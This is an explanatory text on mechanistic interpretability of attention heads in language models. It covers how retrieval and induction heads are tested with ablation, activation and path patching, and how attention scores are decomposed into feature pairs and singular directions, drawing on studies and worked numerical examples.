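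In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 20 in-context heads reduced performance on questions that came with a text about as much as removing the 100 heads with the highest copy scores. Removing parametric heads had little effect on those questions, and when the text contained a false fact, removing them made the model slightly more likely to give the answer from the text. But removing in-context heads also hurt performance when there was no text. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some of these heads process the question itself.

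The researchers traced each head's contribution back to the tokens it read. Task heads mainly use the question's tokens and are most prominent in the middle layers, while retrieval heads mainly use the answer's tokens in the text and are most prominent in later layers. When the researchers copied the outputs of task heads from a prompt with a question into a prompt without one, Llama usually answered the missing question (94.75% recall, compared with 18% for random heads).

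In one test of the retrieval heads, researchers hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and increased the heads' attention to it at the end of the text. Llama then reproduced the title with 93.45% recall, compared with 15.94% when they did the same with random heads. The retrieval heads can therefore copy text they attend to. But since the researchers set the attention themselves, the experiment doesn't show how the heads find the right position.

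## How can one test whether a head does the retrieving?

A detector such as the copy score produces a list of heads that appear to retrieve information. To test whether the model relies on them, a researcher changes something inside the model while it runs and measures the effect on the answer. The researcher can remove a head, change which positions it attends to, or change the information it passes on, and each of these tests something different. All of them require making the same change to other heads for comparison, because a drop in accuracy means little on its own.

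### Changing one fact

Suppose a text contains the sentences "Yuki lives in Kyoto. Ken lives in Nara." and, after a long unrelated passage, ends with "Yuki lives in". A second text is identical except that Yuki lives in Osaka. If each city's name is a single token, the two texts line up token by token. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend pairs like this because everything else about the text stays constant.

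Say that in the original text the logit of "Kyoto" is 4 higher than the logit of "Osaka", and in the changed text it is 4 lower. The head under test attends from the last position to Yuki's city and adds 1.5 to that city's logit. (All these numbers are invented.) The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the changed text and save the head's output at the last position.
2. Run the model on the original text, but replace the head's output at the last position with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual.
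3. Measure the gap between the two logits again.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts. The results depend on whether later layers react to the change.

| Head's output in the original text | Adds to "Kyoto" | Adds to "Osaka" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
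| Unchanged | 1.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average over texts about Kyoto, Osaka and Nara | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Output from the changed text | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The last row is a clear positive result. The gap shrinks by 3, half because the "Kyoto" logit falls and half because the "Osaka" logit rises. A replacement that simply damages the model can also shrink the gap, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. They also prefer logit differences to accuracy when searching for important components. In every row, "Kyoto" still beats "Osaka", so accuracy would not change.

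If the head attended to the city but wrote nothing about it, the gap would stay at 4.0. This negative result would apply only to information that differs between the two texts. A head that signals that a place name comes next would write the same thing in both, so the test would not detect it, even if the model's answer depends on that signal.

Zero ablation can change a model's output even when the head carries no information about the answer, because later layers may depend on the head's usual output. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, reserves zeroing for cases without a matched pair of inputs.

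Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the texts used for the average, so the choice of texts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. If they had averaged over their sentences about Mary and John, the average would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice.

### Separating where a head reads from what it carries

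Replacing a head's whole output doesn't show whether its attention pattern or its values made the difference, but copying only one of them from the other run can. In the pair about Yuki, the head attends to the same position in both texts, but the city at that position differs. Copying only the pattern therefore changes nothing, while copying only the values has the same effect as replacing the whole output.

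To test how the head chooses which position to read, one has to change only the question, for example by ending the second text with "Ken lives in". Because of the causal mask, everything before the question is then identical in the two runs, including the values at both cities. Copying the attention pattern from the second run into the first makes the head read "Nara", while copying the values at the cities changes nothing. Baherwani and colleagues patched attention patterns in the same way between training checkpoints.

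A researcher can also block a single attention link by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call this attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested each of two models on about 1,200 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple" from memory. They stopped the last position from reading the subject ("Beats Music") in several neighbouring layers at once. In the middle-to-upper layers, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation ("is owned by") first and information about the subject later.

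Geva and colleagues blocked each link in all of a layer's heads at once, so their experiment shows when information travels but not which head carries it. They also found that information about the subject builds up mainly through early feed-forward blocks. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers play a larger role than feed-forward blocks in Qwen-based models, so the mechanism may differ between model families.

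Knocking out a link also changes the other attention weights in its row. The remaining weights must still sum to 1, so if the blocked link had a weight of 0.9, every other weight grows tenfold. Some of the damage may therefore come from what the head now reads from other positions. A knockout that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the information may have taken another route. For example, an earlier head might have copied "Kyoto" to the full stop after it, where the last position can still read it.

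### Tracing a circuit with path patching

Ordinary patching changes the input of every later component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the replaced output only to chosen components, so it can show which heads feed which. They used it to trace the Mary and John task backwards from the output, and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads that carries out roughly this procedure:

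1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before. Some attend to the first "John", and others are induction heads that attend to the word after it.
2. At the last position, four S-Inhibition Heads read this information from the second "John". They write a signal into the stream that steers later heads away from John.
3. The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

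The evidence for the second step came from replacing the S-Inhibition Heads' output only where it enters the Name Mover Heads' queries. The Name Mover Heads then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Further experiments separated two parts of the signal, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, and showed that the position mattered more.

The circuit also led to the prediction that if the model selects the name that occurs only once, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away, GPT-2 small preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the sentence repeated John's name instead, the share was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

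### Why a harmless ablation proves little

The Name Mover Heads contribute more to the correct answer than any other heads in the circuit. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three by replacing their outputs with averages, the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers picked out the eight with the largest effect after the removal and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of these had already behaved much like Name Mover Heads before the removal, while the others had different attention patterns, such as attending equally to both names. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they didn't test this.

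Ablation alone would have suggested that the model hardly uses the Name Mover Heads. Path patching showed their importance because it measured their direct effect on the logits while the rest of the model ran normally. When a head has a large direct effect but a small ablation effect, other components are probably compensating for its loss. This compensation is often partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which backup components restored about 70% of what an ablation removed.

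The direction of patching also matters. In the first example, one could copy the head's output from the original text into the changed text and see whether the model predicts "Kyoto" again. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and the opposite direction noising. Suppose two heads can each supply the answer alone. Noising one of them has no effect, but denoising either restores the answer. If the answer instead depends on both heads, as in the induction circuit, noising either one removes the answer, but denoising only one may not restore it. Similarly, Kadem and Zheng point out that the effect of ablating a head depends on which other heads are still working.

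These cases separate three properties of a set of heads:

- The set is *necessary* if the model fails without it. Each single head in it may still be dispensable.
- It is *sufficient* if the model still succeeds when only these heads carry the relevant information.
- It is *complete* if it includes every head that the model uses for the task, including backups.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was sufficient by mean-ablating every head outside it. The average logit gap was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. They did not ablate the feed-forward blocks, so the heads are sufficient only in combination with those blocks. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's gap.

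But the smaller circuit was clearly incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed the same groups of heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model, the full model did much better because it still had its backups. The 26-head circuit passed this test for random groups and for whole classes of heads. It failed when they searched for the group that would make the circuit's gap differ most from the model's, with differences as large as 3.09. So even this closely studied circuit leaves out something the model can use.

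### Controls in a worked case

Bayram, an independent researcher, applied many of the usual controls in a June 2026 preprint. The models had to recall a random five-character passphrase from a text of up to 4,096 tokens. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its largest attention weight at the answer position fell on the passphrase sentence often enough. OLMo-2 7B had 87 such heads. Zeroing the outputs of all 87 lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while zeroing 87 random other heads left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing 58 retrieval heads lowered recall to 0.58, and zeroing 58 random heads again had no effect.

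The random-head control shows that losing 87 heads is not enough by itself to cause the failure. But retrieval heads tend to cluster in certain layers, and those layers might be more important in general, so a stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers. A task that needs no retrieval is also useful for checking whether the model can still write coherent text, because if it can't, it can't repeat a passphrase either. Bayram calls the result a double dissociation, but that term normally requires a second task that depends on the other group of heads.

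The scoring also exaggerates differences, because an answer counts only if all five characters are right. If each character had an independent 90% chance of being correct, recall would be $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, close to Qwen's 0.58, so the drop may come from a fairly mild loss of precision.

*Zeroing part of a head.* Bayram's second experiment has better controls and builds on *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2025). Chiang and Yogatama masked some of the 128 query dimensions in the retrieval heads of three models and had each model answer questions from 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent.

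| Model | Unmasked | 32 fastest-rotating dimensions masked | 32 slowest masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 53.4 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 56.5 | 0.6 |

Only the slow dimensions match content reliably over long distances. When Chiang and Yogatama masked only the 16 slowest in Llama, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 13.8% if the answer was in the first document, but did not fall if it was in the last, right before the question. This is expected if the slow dimensions serve long-range retrieval, though Qwen's accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was.

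Bayram repeated the experiment on the passphrase task and added a comparison with random dimensions. In OLMo-2, Bayram removed increasing numbers of dimensions from the 30 heads with the highest retrieval scores.

| Dimensions zeroed in each head | Recall, slowest dimensions | Recall, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
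| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing several different numbers of dimensions is more informative than testing only one. Zeroing 8 has almost no visible effect, while zeroing 64 does severe damage even when the dimensions are chosen at random. The contrast with the random choice is clearest at 32. The steady decline also makes it less likely that the result comes from one lucky setting.

Bayram also zeroed 16 slow dimensions in other heads from the same layers, and recall stayed at 1.00. On ordinary text without a passphrase, perplexity rose by only 0.9%. The effect is less specific in Qwen2.5-7B, where zeroing 16 slow dimensions lowered recall to about 0.31 but also raised perplexity by 10%. The same change in other heads lowered recall to 0.92.

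A test can miss an effect if it changes too few heads. In OLMo-2, zeroing 16 dimensions in one head at a time never lowered recall, because the model had performed perfectly and the other heads were enough to maintain that. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing 30% of the retrieval heads lowered recall by 0.045, changing half of them lowered it by 0.585, and changing all of them lowered it by 0.975. Someone who changed only 30% might have concluded that the slow dimensions don't matter.

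*Statistics.* Bayram compared the slow and fast dimensions on the same 200 prompts. In 23 cases, the model answered correctly without the 16 fastest dimensions and wrongly without the 16 slowest, and the reverse never happened. If the two changes were equally harmful, each of these 23 cases would be like a coin flip. The probability of such a one-sided result in either direction is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{23} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-7}$$

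This is McNemar's test, which counts prompts. Prompts are reasonably independent of one another, but heads in the same layer are not, because they read from the same residual stream and may share other properties of that layer.

In another comparison from the study, retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B had larger query weights than other heads, by about half a standard deviation. A test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007. Bayram then shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" many times within each layer. If the difference arises because retrieval heads are more common in layers with large weights, it will remain after this shuffling. The p-value rose to 0.43, so there was no good evidence that retrieval heads had larger query weights than other heads in the same layer.

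Which heads are selected depends on the detector. Bayram also selected heads with a stricter score, based on attention from the answer's own tokens back to the passphrase. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads on at least one list were on both, or about 36% of each list if the lists are equal in length. Zeroing slow dimensions had a strong effect with either list, so the conclusion about those dimensions doesn't depend on one exact set of heads, and it would be wrong to call either list the model's definitive set of retrieval heads.

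A poor detector can also spoil the controls. In Mistral 7B, zeroing slow dimensions in half of the heads on the first list lowered recall by 0.14, but zeroing them in the control heads lowered it to 0.00 in one run and to 0.585 in another. With heads selected by the stricter score, zeroing these dimensions lowered recall to zero, while doing the same in the controls left it at 1.00. The first detector had apparently left important heads among the controls.

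Bayram used passphrases of the same form to detect the heads and to test them. It would be better if the held-out prompts differed in wording and in the kind of fact, since a head might respond to the phrase "secret passphrase" rather than to the question. Chiang and Yogatama's results on ordinary questions reduce this concern for the slow dimensions, but not for the whole-head ablation. Many of Bayram's runs on other models used only one random seed, and no one has independently replicated the study.

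### Strengthening retrieval instead of removing it

If retrieval heads locate useful information, relying on them more should improve a model's answers. DySCO, a method by Ye and colleagues, increases this reliance without retraining by boosting the tokens that retrieval heads attend to most. To check whether the choice of heads matters, they also ran DySCO on Qwen3-8B with 16 random heads in place of 16 retrieval heads.

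| Test | Without DySCO | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a path in a graph, 16,000 tokens | 19 | 33 | 20 |
| LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | 43.4 | 51.2 | 47.0 |
| Multiple choice on long texts, 128,000 tokens | 61 | 66 | 63 |

Nearly all of the gain on the graph task depends on using retrieval heads, but on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about realistic long texts, using random heads instead still gives almost half of the gain. Ye and colleagues suggest that random heads also carry weak signals about which tokens are relevant. Choosing the tokens once at the start, instead of at every step, reduced the gain in all three tests.

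These gains don't show that the retrieval heads normally supply the answer, because DySCO changes what every head attends to. Better access to the right tokens isn't always enough either. On graphs of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 1 to 2.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) uses ablation to create training data. Its method, RetMask, generates one answer with the normal model and another with its retrieval heads masked, then trains the model to prefer the first. As controls, Ma and Okazaki produced the worse answer in other ways. The table gives average scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, at 128,000 tokens.

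| Source of the worse answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 45.62 |
| Other heads masked | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Random heads masked | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |

In Llama, RetMask gained 2.28 points, but using a smaller model's answers gained 1.13, so only about half of the improvement depends on the retrieval heads. The largest relative improvement was in writing answers with citations, where the score rose from 3.09 to 5.25. Ranking passages by relevance also improved substantially, from 13.73 to 18.16. In Qwen, masking random heads worked slightly better than RetMask at this length, although RetMask did best at the four shorter lengths. Ma and Okazaki point out that retrieval is spread over more heads in Qwen. When some are masked, the others compensate, so the answers with and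 without masking differ less and the model has less to learn from.

After training, the copy scores of Llama's 40 masked heads rose by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. This fits the idea that better retrieval caused the improvement, but training could also have changed how later layers use these heads' outputs. Restoring the heads' old outputs in the trained model would help distinguish between these explanations.

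## Which features make a head attend to a position?

A head can score one position above another for any of several reasons, and ablation and patching don't show which. In the text about Yuki and Ken, a head might score "Kyoto" highly because it is a city, because an earlier layer marked it as Yuki's home, or because it is the first of two cities. All three could produce the same attention weight, so researchers split the score into parts to tell them apart.

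### Splitting a score into feature pairs

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for something recognisable, such as "this token is a city". A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to write each residual stream vector as a sum of a few such directions, taken from a dictionary of thousands or millions.

Suppose feature $m$, with direction $f_m$, has strength $\alpha_m$ at the reading position, and feature $n$ has strength $\beta_n$ at the source position. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two stream vectors when the other stays fixed. It therefore multiplies out like a product of two sums:

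$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} \alpha_m\, \beta_n\; f_m^{\top} W_{QK} f_n \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

The error terms cover whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

This example has two features on each side and uses invented numbers. The text ends with "Yuki lives in", and the table gives the terms in the head's scaled score for "Kyoto". Each term is the product of the two features' strengths (in brackets) and the weight the QK circuit gives to the pair.

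| | Key: "a city" (3) | Key: "Yuki's home" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "a city comes next" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Query: "about Yuki" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 |

The total score for "Kyoto" is 6.4. "Osaka" is just as much a city but isn't Yuki's home, so its score is 3.0. The difference of 3.4 gives "Kyoto" 97% of the attention weight if the weight is split between only these two cities.

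The two largest terms for "Kyoto" are equal, but the term for cities is the same at "Osaka", so it explains only why the head prefers cities to other words. The preference for Kyoto over Osaka comes entirely from the right-hand column. The largest terms at one position therefore explain the head's choice only when compared with the terms at competing positions.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) split scores in this way in a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers had earlier drawn graphs of how features influence one another on a given prompt, but treated the attention patterns as fixed. Such a graph could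 show that the model copied a name from an earlier position, but not why it attended there.

In one prompt from Kamath and colleagues, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The heads that carry the name forward attend to its position because of two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers then suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where they enter the QK circuits of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. To get this effect, they had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

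Several feature pairs can contribute independently to one attention score. Suppose the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after "Mary". The match between "Mary" and "the token after Mary" contributes to the score, and so does the match between "name of an aunt or uncle" on both sides. The cross terms are weak, as in the table above.

Some heads seem to respond to whether two things fit together. Kamath and colleagues studied a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and another that does so when it doesn't. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first set and lowers it in the second, while "red" does the reverse. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed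 the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers found no clear signs in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one given.

The error terms, which are the unreconstructed part of the residual stream, sometimes hide an important step. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads attend to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature. Kamath and colleagues could not trace in detail how the model decided which option was correct, because the error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

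### Four heads across ordinary text

A head's behaviour on one prompt may be a small part of what it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool for studying a head across a broad sample of text. The tool shows where the head attends in many examples and computes the feature pairs behind any single link between positions. The paper applies it to four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

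The first is an induction head that matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't occurred before, so literal induction can't explain the link. The strongest feature pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head then copies literally, reading a line break and making a line break more likely, so all of the inexactness is in the QK circuit. Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match antonyms, words across languages, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first item of one list with the first item of another. A detector that checks only for repeated tokens would score such heads too low.

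Another head, which appeared in earlier work on how the model tracks line width, attends from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, it also links the parts of long words that the tokenizer splits, such as "ability" to "interpret", and the two parts of a year, such as "776" to "1" in 1776. To check whether these are distinct behaviours for the head itself, Luger and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the head seems to do three unrelated jobs. Later layers can distinguish the three kinds of output because the head can write in many directions, whereas a single neuron writes in only one.

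The feature pairs for years match "the current token is 1" with a feature for the particular three digits that follow. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, not for every year up to 1999 as the pairs would suggest. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed this limit. The pairs explain why the head attended in a given example, but they don't give a rule for predicting its response to a new year.

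The broader sample suggested that the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions has a more general function. None of the examples with the strongest attention was a multiple-choice question, and the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. But feature pairs from a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue had the same form. A key-side feature marked some content as relevant, and a query-side feature indicated that the model was about to produce content with that mark. The head then copied the marked content.

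The three cases use different features, so they could be separate behaviours that only resemble each other. To check, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for the features closest to it in the output. These also marked kinds of "relevant content", even though their directions in the residual stream were nearly orthogonal. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, all the closest features concerned years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single general function, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they can't describe the function precisely enough to test it on the rest.

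### A head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, and at first the pattern made little sense. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. From "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

To test this systematically, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head had ignored where the cities are, the foreign one would have received the most attention about 20% of the time. Anyone who had taken attention from countries to their own cities as the ground truth would have concluded that this head fails almost completely.

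The head's queries and keys explain this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key matrices reverse this relationship. After subtracting the average vectors, Luger and colleagues found a similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and of 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head lowers the scores of items that belong together, which leaves more attention weight for the item that doesn't belong. They call this same-set suppression.

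One example still looked random. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. The feature pair that contributed most to the score matched Ivory Coast in the query with Zambia in the key. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27. Ivory Coast is an unusually strong case, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 is a fairer measure of how much "Zambia" lowers the weight.

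The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so something must have put the Zambian feature at its position. The only earlier word connected with the country was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues searched for heads that attend from "a" to this word and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head's keys pick up. The two heads work together much like the heads in the induction circuit. Ablating the earlier head would test the link directly.

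Many of this head's examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit the pattern. Some involve no places, and others link places from a single region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues therefore regard same-set suppression as one part of what the head does with places.

### Learning features for attention alone

Sparse autoencoders for the residual stream are trained to reconstruct everything in it, including information that a given attention layer never uses. Much of the variation in attention scores is also irrelevant, because softmax turns all low scores into weights near zero. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* presents a method that learns only the features that affect the attention pattern.

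The training has two steps. First, two networks learn sparse features in parallel, one producing queries from the residual stream and the other producing keys. They are trained mainly so that the resulting attention pattern matches the model's own. The second step gives every pair of a query feature and a key feature a mask value for each head, and trains these values to remove as many pairs as possible without changing the pattern much. This step is needed because the weight between two features can be misleading. It may be large even if the features never occur in the same text, or occur together only at low strength.

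The researchers applied this to three layers of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features per layer, which makes about 69 million possible combinations across each layer's 12 heads. Masking left between 25,000 and 51,000 of them, or less than 0.1%, and the resulting attention patterns preserved almost all of the model's performance. Much of this reduction came from the 80% to 95% of features that were never active, so removing them had no effect. Among the active features, masking still removed 80% to 90% of the pairs.

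As a test, the researchers looked at a Name Mover Head and a Negative Name Mover Head in layer 10. The same feature pair accounted for most of the attention to names in both heads, as expected if they have similar attention patterns. The name feature on the key side also matched several query features, including one active on prepositions and conjunctions and another active on titles that come before a name. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may have so many apparently redundant heads for copying names because the heads specialise in different contexts.

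One query feature, active on a large share of tokens, seems to make several heads attend to the beginning-of-text marker, the attention sink, when they have nothing to retrieve. The feature at first seemed meaningless, but one of its strongest partners was a key feature active only on that marker. Many other features remained opaque, and the researchers note that it is easy to misinterpret a feature from the texts that activate it most.

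Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used only weights to pick out features from existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For each head in the next layer, they computed the score between every two features and applied softmax as if the features were positions. They called a feature a query specialist if more than 95% of its simulated attention went to ten key features. They then removed each specialist on the prompt where it was most active and measured how much the head's attention changed. As a control, they removed another feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Removing the specialist had the larger effect in 93% to 100% of the comparisons, typically by a factor of at least 43. The weights can therefore be used to identify features that steer attention, despite the risk of misleading pairs. Because each feature was tested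 only on the prompt where it was most active, the results don't show how much these features matter in ordinary text.

### Tracing the signals behind an attention weight

Feature pairs explain a score, but softmax makes the weight depend on the scores of all positions. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduce a method called ACC++ that explains the weight itself and also identifies which earlier components caused it. It needs no trained dictionary. Instead, it uses the singular value decomposition of the QK matrix, which splits the matrix into paired directions:

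$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ is its partner on the key side, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pairing. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) gives a reason to expect these directions to be meaningful. A head that has to recognise several pairs of vectors can tell them apart best when its singular directions line up with them, provided the vectors on each side are orthogonal to one another. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in a toy model, a few directions accounted for the attention between two tokens only when the tokens contained a relevant feature pair. But heads that detect whether two tokens are identical may not work this way, since they don't just test for a few fixed directions.

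For one head and one link from a reading position to a source position, ACC++ works as follows:

1. It splits the stream at the reading position into the outputs of all earlier components, and each output into its parts along the directions $u_k$. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. The contributions of all the candidates add up exactly to the head's scores.
2. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, taking the competing positions into account.
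3. It removes the candidates in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

It then does the same on the source side with the directions $v_k$. For the estimate, let $s_j$ be what a candidate adds to the score of position $j$, and $a_j(t)$ the weight on $j$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$. The candidate's contribution to the weight on position $j$ is

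$$\int_0^1 a_j(t)\Big(s_j - \sum_k a_k(t)\, s_k\Big)\, dt$$

A signal that raises every position's score equally gets zero credit. In the example with two cities, a signal that only indicates that a city comes next would get little credit for the choice of "Kyoto" over "Osaka".

ACC++ traces a whole circuit by starting from the components that directly affect the answer and repeating the procedure for every head it encounters as it works backward. The original method, ACC, treated components and directions separately and used scores instead of weights. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, ACC's circuits had 639 connections on average, compared with 154 for ACC++. In Gemma 2 2B, the average fell from 7,086 to 215 connections. Removing the selected signals hurt the models' performance on the task much more than removing random signals, though it barely changed the residual stream as a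 whole.

Franco and colleagues then asked a language model to describe each signal based on the texts in which it was strongest, and had a language model judge whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if its description did so reliably, which is a fairly lenient test. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

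The circuits differ from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, they form two clusters, depending on whether the recipient is named first or second in the sentence. One of the Name Mover Heads is in both clusters but receives very different signals in each. If Jack is named first and gives something to Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". The Name Mover Head matches this mark with one that another head wrote at the last position. When the recipient is named first, that mark can't identify them, and the head relies on vaguer signals about parallel structure. This suggests that the single circuit Wang and colleagues described combines at least two ways of finding the recipient. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depend on the wording of the sentence instead.

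In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genealogical distance, but this is based on only six language pairs.

When a signal comes from a feed-forward block, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the block to produce it. Its threshold is a rule of thumb, set at 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight that uniform attention would give. A lower threshold produces larger circuits, so a circuit's size depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

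### Testing a decomposition on known features

Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so it is hard to check whether any of these methods finds them. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) first tested their method on a task whose features they had built. A single attention head received 16 vectors, each containing two random codes and a label. Another vector contained the same two codes as one of the 16, and the head had to find the match and output its label.

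To isolate the first code, they compared keys whose first code matched the query with keys whose first code didn't, while keeping the second code the same. With $q$ for the query, and $k^{+}$ and $k^{-}$ for the two kinds of key, they computed

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^{\top}\big]$$

Everything unrelated to the first code cancels out, so the singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions the head uses for that code and how many there are. The method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as both codes fitted comfortably into the head's queries and keys. Swapping the parts of two keys that lie along the recovered directions for both codes moved all the attention from one position to the other. When the codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions, and the method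 no longer recovered them correctly.

Lee and colleagues then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with texts that list nine objects and the box each one is in, followed by a question such as which box the jam is in. A head can find the box by matching the word "jam". It can also use order, attending to the second box if the jam was the second object in the list. Several heads used both. Order typically took up two or three dimensions and the object's identity nine or ten. Exchanging either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

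Because the score is linear in the query, the researchers could also split it into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. In one example, the order part somewhat favored one wrong box and the identity part somewhat favored another. This would have been easy to miss in the final attention weights. The remainder was not zero, so the order and identity mechanisms don't fully explain where the head attends.

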